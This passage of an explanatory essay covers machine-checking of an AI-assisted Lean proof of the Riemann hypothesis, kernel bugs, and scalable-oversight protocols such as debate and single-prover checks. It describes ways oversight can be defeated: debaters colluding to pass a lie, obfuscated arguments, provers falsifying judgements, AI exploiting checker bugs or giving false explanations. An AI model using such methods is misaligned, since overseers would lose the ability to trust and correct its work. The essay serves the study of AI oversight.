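A proof in Lean spells out every step that a written proof leaves to the reader. The kernel, the small trusted core of the proof checker, tests each step against a fixed set of rules. Consider these three lines:

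1. For every n, if 4 divides n, then 2 divides n.
2. 4 divides 12.
3. 2 divides 12.

To test line 3, the kernel replaces n with 12 in line 1. It then compares the condition with line 2 and the conclusion with line 3, symbol by symbol. This procedure doesn't depend on what "divides" means. Line 1 needs its own proof, and so on back to the axioms.

The kernel checks every step, so its work grows with the length of the proof, unlike the verifier's work in the PCP theorem. But the kernel itself stays the same size. As in a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier can be convinced that the claim is true without learning why, although here the whole argument is available to anyone able to follow it.

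### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained how to judge such a claim in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. He asks whether the formal statement matches the theorem people care about, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered the questions one by one and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

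The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what we intended. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will pass. If someone defined the zeta function so that it had no zeros, the formal version of the Riemann hypothesis would be trivially true, and proving it would not prove the actual Riemann hypothesis.

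People therefore had to read the statement and the definitions behind it. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. According to Maier, members of the community read the definitions by hand and confirmed that they express the classical hypothesis, with the trivial zeros excluded. This step still required understanding, but a manageable amount, because the zeta function is a standard object. Other statements require much more. According to Buzzard's post, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom had proved in Lean, about 5,600 lines contain the relevant definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. There is no comparable statement of what it means for an AI system to behave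 safely.

The definitions can also be checked indirectly. Maier reports that the proof, combined with earlier Lean work, yields Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but can be stated without the zeta function. According to the inequality, the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than 1.781 × n × ln(ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm and 1.781 is rounded. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. Someone who distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can read this statement instead. If that definition had made the hypothesis trivially true, it is hard to see how Robin's inequality could have followed.

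Compiling the code means having Lean process all of it without errors, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he made no claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores. He ran the code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the system, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported compiling the code successfully within a day, and all of them produced the same raw proof file.

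Code can compile and still prove something other than what it seems to prove, for example by redefining a term or adding an axiom that assumes the result. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this file with Alpöge's theorem and found that the statements match. One of them, Comparator, also confirms that a proof uses no axioms beyond a permitted list, and the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists what a user has to assume, including that the code cannot escape from the sandbox and that the kernel is correct.

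Buzzard's remaining question was about bugs in the kernel. By the time of the joint statement, several checkers had accepted the proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records a separate check at the University of Waterloo, where Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 modules and an independent kernel, nanoda, accepted the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on. On 22 November a few of the slowest runs had not finished, including the kernel stages of the official Comparator run, which Buzzard was waiting for.

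A much shorter proof soon made those runs less important. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewritten version that proves the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. A day later Rubinstein reported that it had passed Comparator's strictest mode, in which six kernels accepted it after five hours. Rubinstein ran the test without a sandbox because the computers did not allow one, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the same test inside a sandbox and got the same result.

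### Who checks the checker?

Yampolskiy has argued that verification leads to an infinite regress. A verifier can be wrong, so it needs its own verifier, which needs another, and so on. If every verifier were as complicated as the thing it checked, the regress would make checking pointless.

A kernel reduces what we have to trust from 17 million lines of code to one small program, which never has to grow with the proofs it checks. Finding a fault in the kernel improves the checking of every theorem in Lean. It is also small enough for other people to write their own versions. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counts 36 checkers in a public collection.

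Even a small program like Lean's kernel can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that passed the kernel's checks. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check certain parts of a definition that disappear during processing. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement would follow. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

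The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which is more worrying for the regress. It passed because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its author had copied that part of the design.

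The logician Lawrence Paulson doubts that extra checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura answers that independent checking still works as long as users keep both programs up to date, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs. I think de Moura is right that a second checker makes cheating harder, but the episode rules out treating the checkers' errors as statistically independent. A prover that knows both programs can search for a false proof that both accept.

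Lean's developers have since tried to prove that a checker is correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche, a kernel with a formal proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. If set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm can't accept a contradiction, however cleverly the prover constructs one. The compiler that turns the algorithm into a running program could still have bugs, so Joachim Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm.

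| Checker | Relation to the others | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | The official version | Accepted the false Collatz disproof before the fix |
| nanoda | Independent, written in Rust | An older version accepted it through a different bug |
| lean4lean | Copies part of the official design | Had the same bug as the official kernel |
| con-leche | Has a proof of consistency | Relies on Lean's compiler and runtime |
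| con-ron | Rust version of con-leche | Relies on Rust's compiler and the tool linking it to con-leche |

Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision, so Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed a checker that Claude had written. Nobody has to trust Claude, though, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, and the kernels that people wrote also accepted the Riemann proof.

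The regress does not end in absolute certainty. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, set theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Con-leche's guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that set theory is consistent, as does most of modern mathematics. The other remaining risks are a fault that several kernels or compilers share and a mistake in the theorem's statement that every reader missed. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything being wrong was "approximately zero", which seems fair, since mathematicians accept long written proofs on much weaker evidence.

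The risk could grow as AI systems get better at finding bugs, which is why the consistency proof is worth having. Breitner reports a spike in kernel bugs in 2026, when strong models began looking for them, but has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked.

### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

Most AI proofs come with a written version, which a Lean check does not necessarily cover. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a true theorem with a wrong proof. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on factoring the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on the claim that neither factor is negative. This factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. When asked to put the argument into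 Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A reader who saw only that the Lean code compiled might conclude that the written argument was also correct.

They found similar mismatches in a major result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of liquids and gases, can "blow up" in a finite time. It published a paper and Lean code. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function and its derivatives (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on) using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs five extra derivatives instead of four, and its proof uses a different argument. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, also with a different argument.

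Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They argue that the paper needs the same scrutiny from referees as any other. They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because the prose can be ambiguous. This result concerns the worst case, and an expert can still compare one lemma with its translation, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

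Alpöge's proof has no written version, so it avoids the problem of a written proof that doesn't match the formal one. But any explanation of the proof brings the problem back, because the kernel doesn't check the explanation. Yampolskiy's warning about misleading explanations therefore still applies. A superhuman system could supply a correct theorem, a valid formal proof and a false explanation of why the theorem is true, and the check, which can expose only a false theorem, would miss the false explanation.

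### A 940-page proof for human readers

Hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another proposed proof of the hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on it for 12 years without AI. According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had been studying it for months, and the plan was to spend another year refining it and showing it to experts before making it public. Torres writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it, found with the help of AI models.

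The comparison is a little unfair to Masullo, whose draft came out a year early and who, as Mowshowitz notes, considers it far from ready. Still, the draft was slow to check even though it was readable. A person can follow each page of such a manuscript and miss a gap between page 200 and page 700, while the kernel rejects any proof with a gap. The reports also fit Christiano's view that AI critics can find flaws for people to confirm. But if the critics had found nothing, the draft would still have needed its year of expert reading.

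### The four-colour dispute

Mathematicians and philosophers had a similar argument in the 1970s. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by reducing it to nearly 2,000 configurations and having a computer check them. The check took more than a thousand hours, and no person could repeat it by hand.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this result changed what "proof" means. A traditional proof, he said, is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look over all of it and see that the conclusion follows. Appel and Haken's argument had a gap that only a computer run could fill. Tymoczko considered the run a kind of experiment, so the theorem rested partly on empirical evidence that the machine had worked properly. Paul Teller replied a year later that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what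 makes it one, so finding another reliable way to check does not change the concept of proof.

I think Teller's reply better describes how mathematicians now behave. Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, and *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists it as an ordinary example of formalisation. But Tymoczko was right that computer checking brings in empirical evidence. People are confident in Alpöge's proof partly because different programs on different machines gave the same answer.

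The Riemann proof is less well understood than Appel and Haken's but much better checked. Appel and Haken understood their own strategy and left only the cases to the computer, while Alpöge could not explain large parts of his argument. But no kernel checked the results of Appel and Haken's programs, and the part of their proof that people checked by hand contained errors that they later had to repair.

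Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a more personal version of Tymoczko's worry in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts. He believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", since he does not know a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. By that standard, most mathematicians rely on authority for most of the theorems they use. A sceptic with a large enough computer can at least rerun the Lean check, and Rubinstein's scripts are public for this purpose.

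### What people lose without an explanation

For some purposes, knowing that a theorem is true is enough. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, and the test is always right if the Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. A programmer who uses the test benefits fully from the new proof without reading it. Thousands of other published results assume the hypothesis, and those that need only the versions Alpöge proved no longer depend on a conjecture.

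Mathematicians want more than this from a proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Someone who knows why a theorem is true can often tell which related claims should also hold, or use the same idea on another problem. Alpöge expects his method to prove a still broader version of the hypothesis, but other mathematicians can't judge whether it will from the kernel's check, which covers only the five theorems.

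In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede conclude that AI has not really produced a proof, which they define as something that people can share, follow and gain insight from. They admit that human proofs are often full of gaps and small mistakes. Their definition describes well what mathematicians value, but refusing to call the AI's work a proof does not affect whether the hypothesis is true or how sure people can be of it.

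The mathematician Terence Tao treats understanding a result as a separate job from proving it. He ranked Alpöge's result as the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results that appeared on 20 November, because it existed only in Lean. In a lecture that summer, which McBurnett quotes, he had argued that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for digesting proofs, until a result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose comments Torres summarises, expects distilling the ideas to take years.

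That work has begun. Sernau's rewrite shows that most of the original length was unnecessary, as Alpöge had guessed, but its 76,000 lines of code are not an explanation either. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page working guide, written with three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims but does not yet prove any of them outright. The number theorist Jack Thorne has also lectured on the proof in Cambridge, to a nearly overflowing lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

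## Whether the theorems hold when the judge is a person

Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because the hypothesis has a formal statement, but nobody has a formal statement of "this contract is fair to both sides" or "this study has no serious flaws". People settle such claims by judgement, which is slow and expensive, and checking a large piece of AI work may take thousands of judgements. Some complexity theorists are studying whether interactive proofs can also help check claims like these.

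The theorems treat the person as an oracle that the prover and the verifier can question but not inspect. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for instance, represents human judgement as a function that takes a question and returns yes or no. A task is then a computer program in which some steps require asking the oracle.

The AI safety researchers Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving give an example in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the rest statistically. A computer can do the statistics, but a person has to judge whether a flaw is "clear". If there are 500 studies and each requires 20 such judgements, the task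 requires 10,000.

An AI prover can use little compute to predict how a person would answer each question. But the verifier has to ask a real person, so the amount of work in checking depends mainly on how many questions the verifier asks.

### Where the sum-check breaks down

The sum-check ends with the verifier computing a value such as f(5, 7) on its own. Suppose f stands for a person's verdict on four versions of a contract. Let x be 1 if the seller may raise the price and 0 if not, and let y be 1 if the buyer may cancel and 0 if not. The person can judge all four versions, but x = 5 and y = 7 don't describe any contract.

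The verifier could try to fill the gap with algebra. Suppose the person calls a contract fair if it has both optional terms or neither. Let x and y each be 1 if the contract includes the corresponding term and 0 if it doesn't. The polynomial 1 − x − y + 2xy then equals 1 for the fair contracts and 0 for the others, and at x = 5 and y = 7 its value is 59. If the person had rejected the version with both terms, the polynomial would be 1 − x − y + xy and its value there would be 24. Changing any one of the four verdicts changes the value at (5, 7), so the verifier has to know all four to compute it. With 100 optional terms, the verifier would need 2¹⁰⁰ verdicts.

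A cleverer protocol with a single prover can't solve this in general. Suppose the claim is that a person would answer yes to all of 2¹⁰⁰ questions. When the claim is true, the honest prover exchanges messages with the verifier, who asks the person a million of the questions and accepts. Now suppose one answer, chosen at random, is changed to no. A lying prover can send the same messages the honest one would have sent before the change. The verifier will notice only if it asks the question whose answer changed, which has a probability below 1 in 10²⁴.

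Given enough time, a computer with little memory could decide the same claim by asking all the questions one after another. So with such an oracle, a problem can be in PSPACE without having an interactive proof. In the 1990s complexity theorists showed that IP and PSPACE also differ, with probability one, if the oracle is random, meaning that a coin toss fixes each answer in advance. The PCP theorem, which is about spot-checking long proofs, can also fail with an oracle.

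### Irving's rule

A theorem relativises if it remains true when all parties can consult the same oracle. Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed as a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Chen, Kalai and Xi quote this rule in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) and write that the search for relativising results led researchers to study debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

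Irving qualified the rule in several ways. He did not define exactly when a result fails to relativise, and he thought finding an application that broke the rule could be good news, because methods that don't relativise are often more powerful. The rule also applies only where the verifier is a person or something similarly opaque, so oracles are not a concern if Lean's kernel can do the checking. And a result that relativises may still be useless in practice, because an oracle for human judgement represents what people can't judge but leaves out what the AI systems can't work out.

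A random oracle is also a less predictable judge than a person. Someone who objects to one clause in a contract will usually object to similar clauses, whereas a random oracle's answer to one question gives no information about its answer to any other. The impossibility results therefore leave open a single-prover protocol for human judges, but they show that it would have to rely on some regularity in the judge's answers or in the task, and that its designers would have to know this regularity exists.

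According to *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), the original theorem, IP = PSPACE, still holds if the parties can also consult a low-degree extension of the oracle. This extension is a polynomial that agrees with the oracle on ordinary questions and also has values at points like (5, 7). A trusted computer could calculate such an extension for a small database, but a person can't answer questions from it.

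### Two provers who disagree

A second prover solves the problem of the changed answer. If a person would say no to one of the 2¹⁰⁰ questions, and the second prover knows which one, it can name that question, and the verifier needs to ask only that one.

In 2018, Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to train and supervise AI systems. They proved that DEBATE = PSPACE, where DEBATE is the class of questions that a judge with limited computing time can settle by watching a debate between two provers with unlimited computing power. Unlike IP = PSPACE, this theorem holds relative to any oracle.

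The proof treats a claim as a game of alternating choices, like the grandmaster's mate in 12. One prover defends the claim by playing White and the other attacks it by playing Black. They play a single line of at most 23 moves instead of writing out quadrillions of lines, and the judge only has to recognise whether the final position is checkmate. This works because White can force mate against any defence if the claim is true, and Black can escape if it is false.

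This argument uses no polynomials, so a person can decide who has won. The last line of the game could be "and the judge finds this plan acceptable". A game with 20 yes-or-no choices has over a million possible endings, and the person judges only one of them.

The same idea works for long computations. Suppose debater A claims that a computer with a small memory prints "yes" after 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A states what the memory contains halfway through. If the claim is false, at least one half of the computation can't go as A says, and debater B picks such a half. A then states what the memory contains halfway through that half, and they repeat the process. After 100 rounds, one step is left. The judge checks it, asking a person one question if necessary.

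A judge doesn't need to read much of a debate either. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that if a circuit with s gates can compute the answer, a suitable debate exists in which the judge inspects at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a trillion gates, that is about 43 bits.

The sum-check protects the verifier however the prover behaves, but a debate protects the judge only if at least one debater argues for the truth and argues well. Two copies of a model could collude to let a lie pass. Chen and colleagues also point out that the debaters need equal abilities and the right incentives. The usual reason to expect a debater to be honest is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, but Irving, Christiano and Amodei acknowledged that this might be false.

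*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a different objection. The theorem describes perfect players, but real debaters have to learn from training, so it doesn't show that people could supervise models that solve any problem in PSPACE. The paper therefore argues that a theory of oversight should focus on learning.

### Debaters with a realistic amount of work

In the game about the long computation, an honest A has to know the memory's contents after 2⁹⁹ steps, which no physical computer could work out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest side does little more work than the task itself requires. The simplest has three steps:

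1. Debater A writes out a complete record of the task, with a predicted human answer wherever the instructions call for a judgement.
2. Debater B points to one step and says that it is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question. A wins if the step is right, and B wins if it is wrong.

In the caffeine example, A's record contains 10,000 predicted judgements. If A has passed off a study without a control group as sound, B can point to that entry, and a person then has to look at only that study. If the record has no mistakes, B has to challenge a correct step and loses. An honest B can find a mistake by redoing the task and comparing the results with A's record.

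For a task of T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however large T is. This makes debate attractive for long documents in which a few words matter. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who wrote laws in which a few key phrases gave him great power. The legislators who passed the laws did not notice these phrases, but an equally skilled opponent could have pointed them out.

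People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the 2023 paper also covers a judge whose answers vary at random. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes this version. A predicts the probability of each result, such as a 70% chance that an expert would call a study flawed, and B can dispute the figure. If B does, the verifier asks the oracle repeatedly and awards the debate to whichever side was right. A hundred independent answers would usually be enough to tell 70% from 50%. If B doesn't object, the debaters jointly draw the answer at random, so A can't choose the answer that suits it.

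The saving in human time applies to training, where each debate ends with a person's answer. Once the system is in use, the debaters still argue but nobody judges the debate. Users trust A's output as long as B doesn't report a flaw. Safety depends on how reliably B finds flaws, as it does whenever an AI critic reports no problems.

The theorem also requires A to write out the whole task in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider the objection that some AI reasoning can't be written out this way. They reply that human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, and that computer scientists generally believe any reasonable computer can imitate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown can be enormous. If it squares the number of steps, a million steps of AI reasoning become a trillion for people. A model may also rely on rules of thumb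 learned from its training data, and the full argument for one of these could be about as long as the data.

Reviewing a contract clause by clause fits the assumption well, as does the caffeine study, but a translator's sense that a sentence sounds wrong fits it badly. Even when every step is easy to judge, the theorem treats the oracle's answers as correct by definition. If experts consistently overlook a certain flaw in studies, an honest debate reaches the conclusion those experts would have reached, including their mistake.

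### Obfuscated arguments

In recursive debate, debaters could avoid writing out a trillion steps by expanding only the part of the argument they disagree about. Debater A splits a claim into subclaims, debater B picks one to dispute, A splits that one, and they continue until they reach a subclaim that a person can judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a large change to a program. B says that a function returns the wrong value. A defends it by tracing the function, B says that one step of the trace misdescribes a library function, and A cites the library's documentation. B replies that the company's servers run a different version of the library. The judge can check the version number without understanding the program.

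This works only if B can tell which subclaim is false, and sometimes B knows that there is a mistake but can't find it. For example, if 8,633 were prime, then by Fermat's little theorem 2⁸⁶³² would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8,633. The remainder is 7,020, so 8,633 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 89 and 97. A faster and more reliable version of this test works for numbers with hundreds of digits that nobody can factor.

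Suppose A claims that such a number is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so A divides the possible factors up to that point into ten intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. B has run the test and knows that one of these ten subclaims is false. To find out which, B would have to find a factor, which is too hard for either debater, so B can only guess. If each subclaim splits into ten more, B has to guess correctly every time, and the chance of doing so over six rounds is one in a million.

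A judge who sees B fail can't tell whether A's argument is sound or too tangled to refute. If the judge rules for A in such debates, false claims will often succeed, but ruling for B will make many true claims fail. In this example the judge could run the test for primes, but for most questions no such test exists. Obfuscated arguments had already come up in practice, in early debate experiments.

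The three-step protocol avoids the problem because A must write out everything, so B never has to guess what a subclaim contains. Brown-Cohen and Irving also explored a way to keep recursion. B would multiply two primes to make a new number, then ask a fresh copy of A whether a given interval contains a factor. Because B would know the factors, it could catch a copy that lied. But the copy might say "I don't know", or notice that the number isn't from the original debate. For some hard problems, no one knows how to generate an example together with its answer.

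### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, no longer requires B to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, answers a question and defends the answer. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few subclaims.
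3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A computer uses these probabilities to draw a random set of true-or-false answers and works out what they imply for the original question. The prover gains points, at the estimator's expense, if it was right about the direction of the error in the earlier estimate. If it was wrong, it loses points.
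5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the next round is about that.
6. In the last round, a person's verdict replaces the random draw.

The prover also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from the estimator's first probability agrees with its answer.

In the example of the number with the hidden factor, the estimator has run the test, so it gives a probability of 0% that the number is prime. It can't tell which interval contains the factor, so it gives each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true, with exactly one false. This agrees with its first estimate. If the prover picks an interval and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing. In the next round the estimator gives each of ten smaller intervals 99%, and the prover is no better off. To win points, the prover would need to know more than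 the estimator about where the factor is.

A different danger for an honest prover is an estimator that lies. If the estimator gives a true claim a low probability, it must also give a wrong probability to at least one subclaim, or contradict itself. Each round, the honest prover picks the subclaim with the worst error and breaks it down further. Eventually the estimator contradicts itself or a person judges the subclaim. Because the stakes rise every round, the estimator then loses more than it gained earlier.

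This works only if small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Suppose a true claim depends on 1,000 subclaims that must all be true. The estimator could give each subclaim a 99.9% chance of being true but give the claim no chance, because those estimates are consistent with exactly one subclaim being false. Each of the 1,000 errors is too small for the prover to gain much from it.

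Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. For 1,000 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 1,000. Their example of a stable argument is about a drug. Suppose 400 out of 600 studies find that it works. This majority disappears only if at least 100 of the 400 are wrong. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong studies is at most four, so the chance that 100 or more are wrong is at most 4%. Here ρ is 4, and it would still be 4 with 6,000 studies in the same proportions.

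The judge doesn't need stability for protection, because a false answer with an unstable argument still loses on average. But an honest prover needs stability to win, so the protocol rejects some true claims. Mathematical claims are an obvious example, because one wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use this protocol for the rest.

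The judge's guarantee also covers only average scores over many questions, so a particular wrong answer may still win. The estimator's work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but the procedure that constructs it requires the true answers. In practice, developers would have to hope that training finds one. They could detect some failures, because the theory predicts how many points a successful honest prover should earn.

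The 2025 version of the main theorem was wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance of one subclaim given the others), and the proof didn't work. Three researchers who have since joined the paper found the error and repaired it in July 2026 by using the separate probability of each subclaim.

### One prover again

Chen and colleagues dropped the second prover because they doubted that two AI models would be equally capable and that one of them would be truthful. With only one prover, the impossibility of interactive proofs with an arbitrary oracle applies again. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) had already made that result much sharper in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (ROM stands for "random oracle model"). They proved that for some tasks of t steps, the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle can't grow more slowly than t, even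 with interaction and a prover whose computing power is limited.

For example, suppose a task asks whether the number of yes answers among 10,000 judgements is even. One false answer reverses the result. A verifier who checks 200 answers at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 5,000 for a 50% chance.

Chen and colleagues avoid such tasks by requiring robustness. A task is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. With 10,000 judgements and ε = 1%, the result must stay the same even if any 100 answers are wrong. A liar must then falsify more than 100 answers to change the result, and random checks can detect that.

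In their most efficient protocol for robust tasks, the prover does the whole task and records every question and answer. It sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of this record, which prevents the prover from changing any entry later. The prover then gives a cryptographic proof that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks a person those questions.

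For ε = 1%, that is 200 questions instead of 10,000. If more than 1% of the recorded answers are false, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. (The theorem guarantees only that a false claim passes at most half the time.) About 690 checks would bring the chance of missing them below one in a thousand. An equally robust task with a million judgements would need no more checks.

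The protocol is sound only against provers that can't break its cryptography. Chen and colleagues give another version that is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but it needs more questions, especially if later questions depend on earlier answers. They also show that one question is enough if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. This could be useful for databases if someone trustworthy answers questions at points such as (5, 7).

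*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) avoids both the rival debater and the robustness condition by having the person sign each answer with a digital signature that nobody else can produce. The prover then shows that it has signed answers supporting the result. In the paper's example, an employer needs to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights. A doctor answers questions about the medical records and signs the answers, and the employer can check the conclusion without seeing the records. The verifier does very little work, but someone still has to make and sign every judgement the task needs. Signatures therefore suit cases where one expert's answers must convince many other people, but they don't help when human judgement is scarce.

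### Which tasks meet the conditions?

The table applies the four methods to a task with 10,000 human judgements.

| Method | Human judgements | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | At most one per debate, if the judge is consistent | One debater is honest and can find any mistake; the AI can write out every step |
| Prover-estimator debate | One question in the last round, but training takes many debates | The true argument is stable; training finds a good estimator |
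| Single prover, 1% robustness | 200 per run | Any 100 wrong answers leave the result unchanged; the prover can't break the cryptography |
| Signed answers | All 10,000, by the signer | The signer is honest and keeps the key secret |

Robustness is a stricter condition than it sounds. In the caffeine example, one wrong answer is enough to exclude a sound study, so a hundred wrong answers could remove 100 of the 500 studies. A dishonest prover would choose the studies that hurt its case most, so the conclusion has to survive losing the most important fifth of the evidence. Some conclusions would survive that loss, but a close result would not.

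The claim "None of the 10,000 clauses in this contract is harmful" isn't robust at all, since one wrong verdict can change the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority. This protects against random slips but not against a prover, which has to falsify only three of the 50,000 answers (0.006%) if five people judge each clause. No general way of adding redundancy can solve this, because one that did would contradict the result of Barbara and colleagues.

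Prover-estimator debate has trouble with the same claim. If the debaters keep splitting the contract in half, they need 14 rounds to reach a single clause, and ρ is 2 in each round. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. Here that is 2¹⁴, or 16,384, which is more than the number of clauses.

Single-prover proofs and prover-estimator debate are thus best suited to claims about what most of the evidence shows. The claim that usually matters for safety is that something harmful never occurs. Doubly-efficient debate is the best of these methods for that claim, but it works only if a rival can find the one harmful clause and is willing to report it.

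Chen and colleagues list as open questions which realistic tasks are robust and whether their protocols would be efficient in practice. They also note that their verifier has a description of the task and lacks only the time to carry it out. The caffeine researcher, who has a list of instructions to follow, is in the same position. Someone who asks an AI for a new theory of physics has no such instructions, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether a similar protocol could exist for tasks that people don't know how to do.

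## Whether weak judges catch stronger models in experiments

The theorems about debate describe honest debaters who never miss a mistake. In experiments, real models argue, and people or weaker models judge. Researchers usually choose questions whose answers they know, hide the answers from the judge, and count how often the judge is right.

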